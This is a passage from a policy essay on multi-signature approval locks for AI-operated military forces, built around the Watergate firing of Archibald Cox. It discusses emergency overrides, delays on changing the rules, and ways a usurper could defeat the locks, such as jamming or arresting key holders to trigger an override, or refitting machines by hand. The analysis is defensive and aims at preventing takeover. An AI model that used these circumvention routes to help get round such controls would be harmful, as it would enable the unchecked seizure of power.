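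In 1973, in what newspapers called the Saturday Night Massacre, President Nixon had to turn to three Justice Department officials before one would dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Cox had insisted that the White House obey a court order to hand over tape recordings of Nixon's conversations. A Justice Department rule protected him from removal "except for extraordinary improprieties", but on Saturday 20 October Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him anyway. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The next in line, Robert Bork, signed the letter dismissing Cox.

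Three days later Bork cancelled the protective rule, and within three weeks he issued an almost identical one. Gesell (1973), in *Nader v. Bork*, called this "simply a ruse" to remove Cox and declared the dismissal illegal, but did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked to return. A lock on AI forces that accepted the attorney general's signature would have accepted Bork's on the evening he fired Cox, and a later ruling could not have recalled those forces.

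Nixon removed Cox but failed to end the investigation. Cox's deputy, Henry Ruth, called the staff together that night and told them walking out could waste six months of work, according to Time's *The Staff Cox Left Behind*. Members of Congress introduced bills to protect the inquiry and began considering impeachment. Gallup found that the dismissal led more Americans to favour impeaching Nixon. Under this pressure the administration appointed another prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who took office on 5 November.

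Jaworski had better protection than Cox. Nixon agreed not to have him dismissed without first consulting eight congressional leaders and finding that their "consensus" supported it. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule bound the executive as long as it remained in force, although an attorney general could in theory revoke it. The Court ordered Nixon to surrender the tapes, and he resigned that August.

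The public and Congress had time to react because an investigation takes months and a successor can resume it. An AI force could surround the Capitol within hours of a compliant official's signature. Nixon's government also depended on people who could quit. Bork later said that refusing to fire Cox would have led to "the decimation of the Justice Department", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Liberals Likely to Cite Bork’s Firing of Watergate Special Prosecutor Cox*. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their effect if AI systems could do civil servants' work. A president might then replace a protesting department as easily as one official.

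An approval system could slow such a purge. A new holder's key might stay inactive for 30 days, while a deputy whom the same branch had chosen in advance signed instead. The law could also require another branch to consent before a holder is removed, though this requirement would be harder to defend in court than it was in Jaworski's time. *Chadha* casts doubt on giving a few members of Congress a veto, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court strengthened the president's power to dismiss executive officials. The president could not dismiss holders who belong to Congress, but their veto would still be open to challenge under *Chadha*.

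### Arguments for the keys

Even imperfect keys would make it hard for a leader to act alone and in secret. With three keys, at least two people besides the leader would have to learn something of the plan, and either could raise the alarm. The three could still keep the plan secret if the leader picked the other two, but that would be much harder if another branch picked one of them.

Separate signatures leave a record, but a leader who succeeds in seizing power can destroy or ignore it, so the record will not deter a leader who is certain of success. It may still deter an official asked to sign, who must usually decide before knowing whether the plot will succeed and may fear a trial if it fails.

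Collecting signatures also takes time, which gives legislators, judges and the press a chance to respond. Delay could be disastrous under attack, but few legitimate reasons for sending an AI force into the country's own capital would be too urgent to wait for a second opinion. The longest waiting periods should therefore apply to domestic deployments and planned offensives.

### Arguments against them

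A key holder could withhold approval to win an unrelated concession, such as keeping open a military base in the holder's district. Congress already bargains this way over budgets, and the constitutional process for declaring war already allows deadlock. Withholding approval is more dangerous when an authorization expires during the fighting. The branches could reduce that danger by voting on renewal months before the expiry date and by giving standing authorization for defence.

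Naming the key holders also tells an enemy whom to kill, bribe or blackmail. Under a 3-of-3 rule, killing one holder disables the force, whereas under a 3-of-5 rule the enemy would have to kill three. Secret deputies would help too, but somebody has to keep checking that every holder and deputy remains trustworthy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns that organisations proud of their carefully screened staff may assume that only other organisations have traitors. In its example, Sikh bodyguards remained in Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's security unit after her crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of them murdered her that October.

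Keys can also blur responsibility. A commander whose mission killed civilians could say that the signers had approved it, and each signer could blame the others. Worse, legislators who had approved the mission would be investigating their own decision, and a court that had signed the order might later have to rule on its legality. Judge Gesell opposed a similar mix of roles in 1973, when some people proposed that judges appoint and supervise the next special prosecutor. He thought that courts "must remain neutral" and that Congress should protect the prosecutor by law.

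Separate, named signatures with written reasons would reduce the blame-shifting. A small committee could hold the legislature's keys and take no part in later inquiries. The objection to giving courts a key is harder to answer, so judges might do better to decide disputes about the approval rule instead, with the power to stop a mission but no duty to approve one.

Finally, citizens and legislators may relax because they believe the locks protect them. To counter complacency among guards, Bunn recommends mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. Testers could likewise send key holders flawed orders and count how many they approve, which would replace the assumed 10 percent with a measured rate. People behave differently when they know they are being tested, as Bunn cautions, so some tests should be unannounced. The tests would have to use keys that no real machine accepts,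 because otherwise an exercise could start a real attack by mistake.

### Emergency overrides

Any government that adopts an approval rule will want an override for when key holders are dead or out of reach. That override is part of the access structure, the list of combinations of key holders sufficient to give approval, whatever the law calls it. If the president can declare an emergency and act alone, that list includes the president alone, and the other keys provide no protection against the president.

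A weaker override would let any two of three holders act when the third does not answer. If each holder can be reached 95 percent of the time, this raises the chance of a decision from 86 to about 99 percent. If mistakes are independent, two holders would wrongly approve a bad order 1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for three. If bad orders arrived at random, the overall chance of wrongly approving one would be only about 0.2 percent, because all three would usually be available.

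If the override opens when a key holder doesn't respond, a usurper has a reason to cut holders off. The lock cannot distinguish a holder who has died from one whose radio is jammed or whom the president's guards have arrested. Letting a holder block the override with a signed refusal helps only while the holder can still send one. A launch vote by a single Minuteman crew has the same weakness, because it takes effect after a delay unless another crew vetoes it.

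The override should therefore cover only actions such as shooting down missiles over the country's own territory, where failing to act because the holders cannot respond is more dangerous than acting because someone has faked their silence. It could expire after a few hours and alert every holder and deputy when someone used it. It should never allow a domestic deployment, because a coup is the most likely reason for legislators to have disappeared from their own capital. If a foreign attack had killed them instead, the country would have to rely on human soldiers and police to keep order until the legislature could appoint new holders.

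### Who may change the rule

Bork needed only three days to cancel the rule that protected Cox. If the president alone could change the list of accepted keys on an AI force, a president plotting to misuse it would change the list first and then issue a validly signed order. Changing the list must therefore be at least as hard as getting approval to use the force. The same protection must cover the number of approvals required, the definition of an emergency and the procedure for replacing a lost key, since changing any of these can have the same effect.

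Requiring both branches to approve such changes would stop a president acting alone, but not one whose party controls Congress and is willing to help. Congress can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority if the president agrees. A constitutional amendment would be harder to repeal but also harder to adopt, because either step takes two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states.

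The machines could also enforce a delay by accepting a new list of keys only 90 days after both branches had signed it. A temporary majority would then be unable to remove the safeguards overnight. A statute ordinarily could not guarantee this delay, because the next Congress could repeal it immediately. But the delay would also apply to good changes, so if voters elected a new Congress to fix a bad approval rule, the machines would not accept the correction for three months. A delay of that length seems defensible, but a permanent lock that no elected government could change would not be.

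The executive would still possess the machines and could replace the locks by hand. Suppose it has 10,000 machines and its mechanics can refit 200 a day. Refitting them all would take 50 days, but a plotter who needed only 1,000 would finish in five. Inspectors who report to Congress would therefore have to visit more often than every five days, and Congress would need soldiers willing to act on their warning.

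A sitting president has little reason to accept all this. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should want protection against coups while they do not know who will be able to stage one. Congress could use that uncertainty by passing the rule now and having it take effect in January 2029, so that it binds a president nobody can yet name. The force would have no such protection until then.
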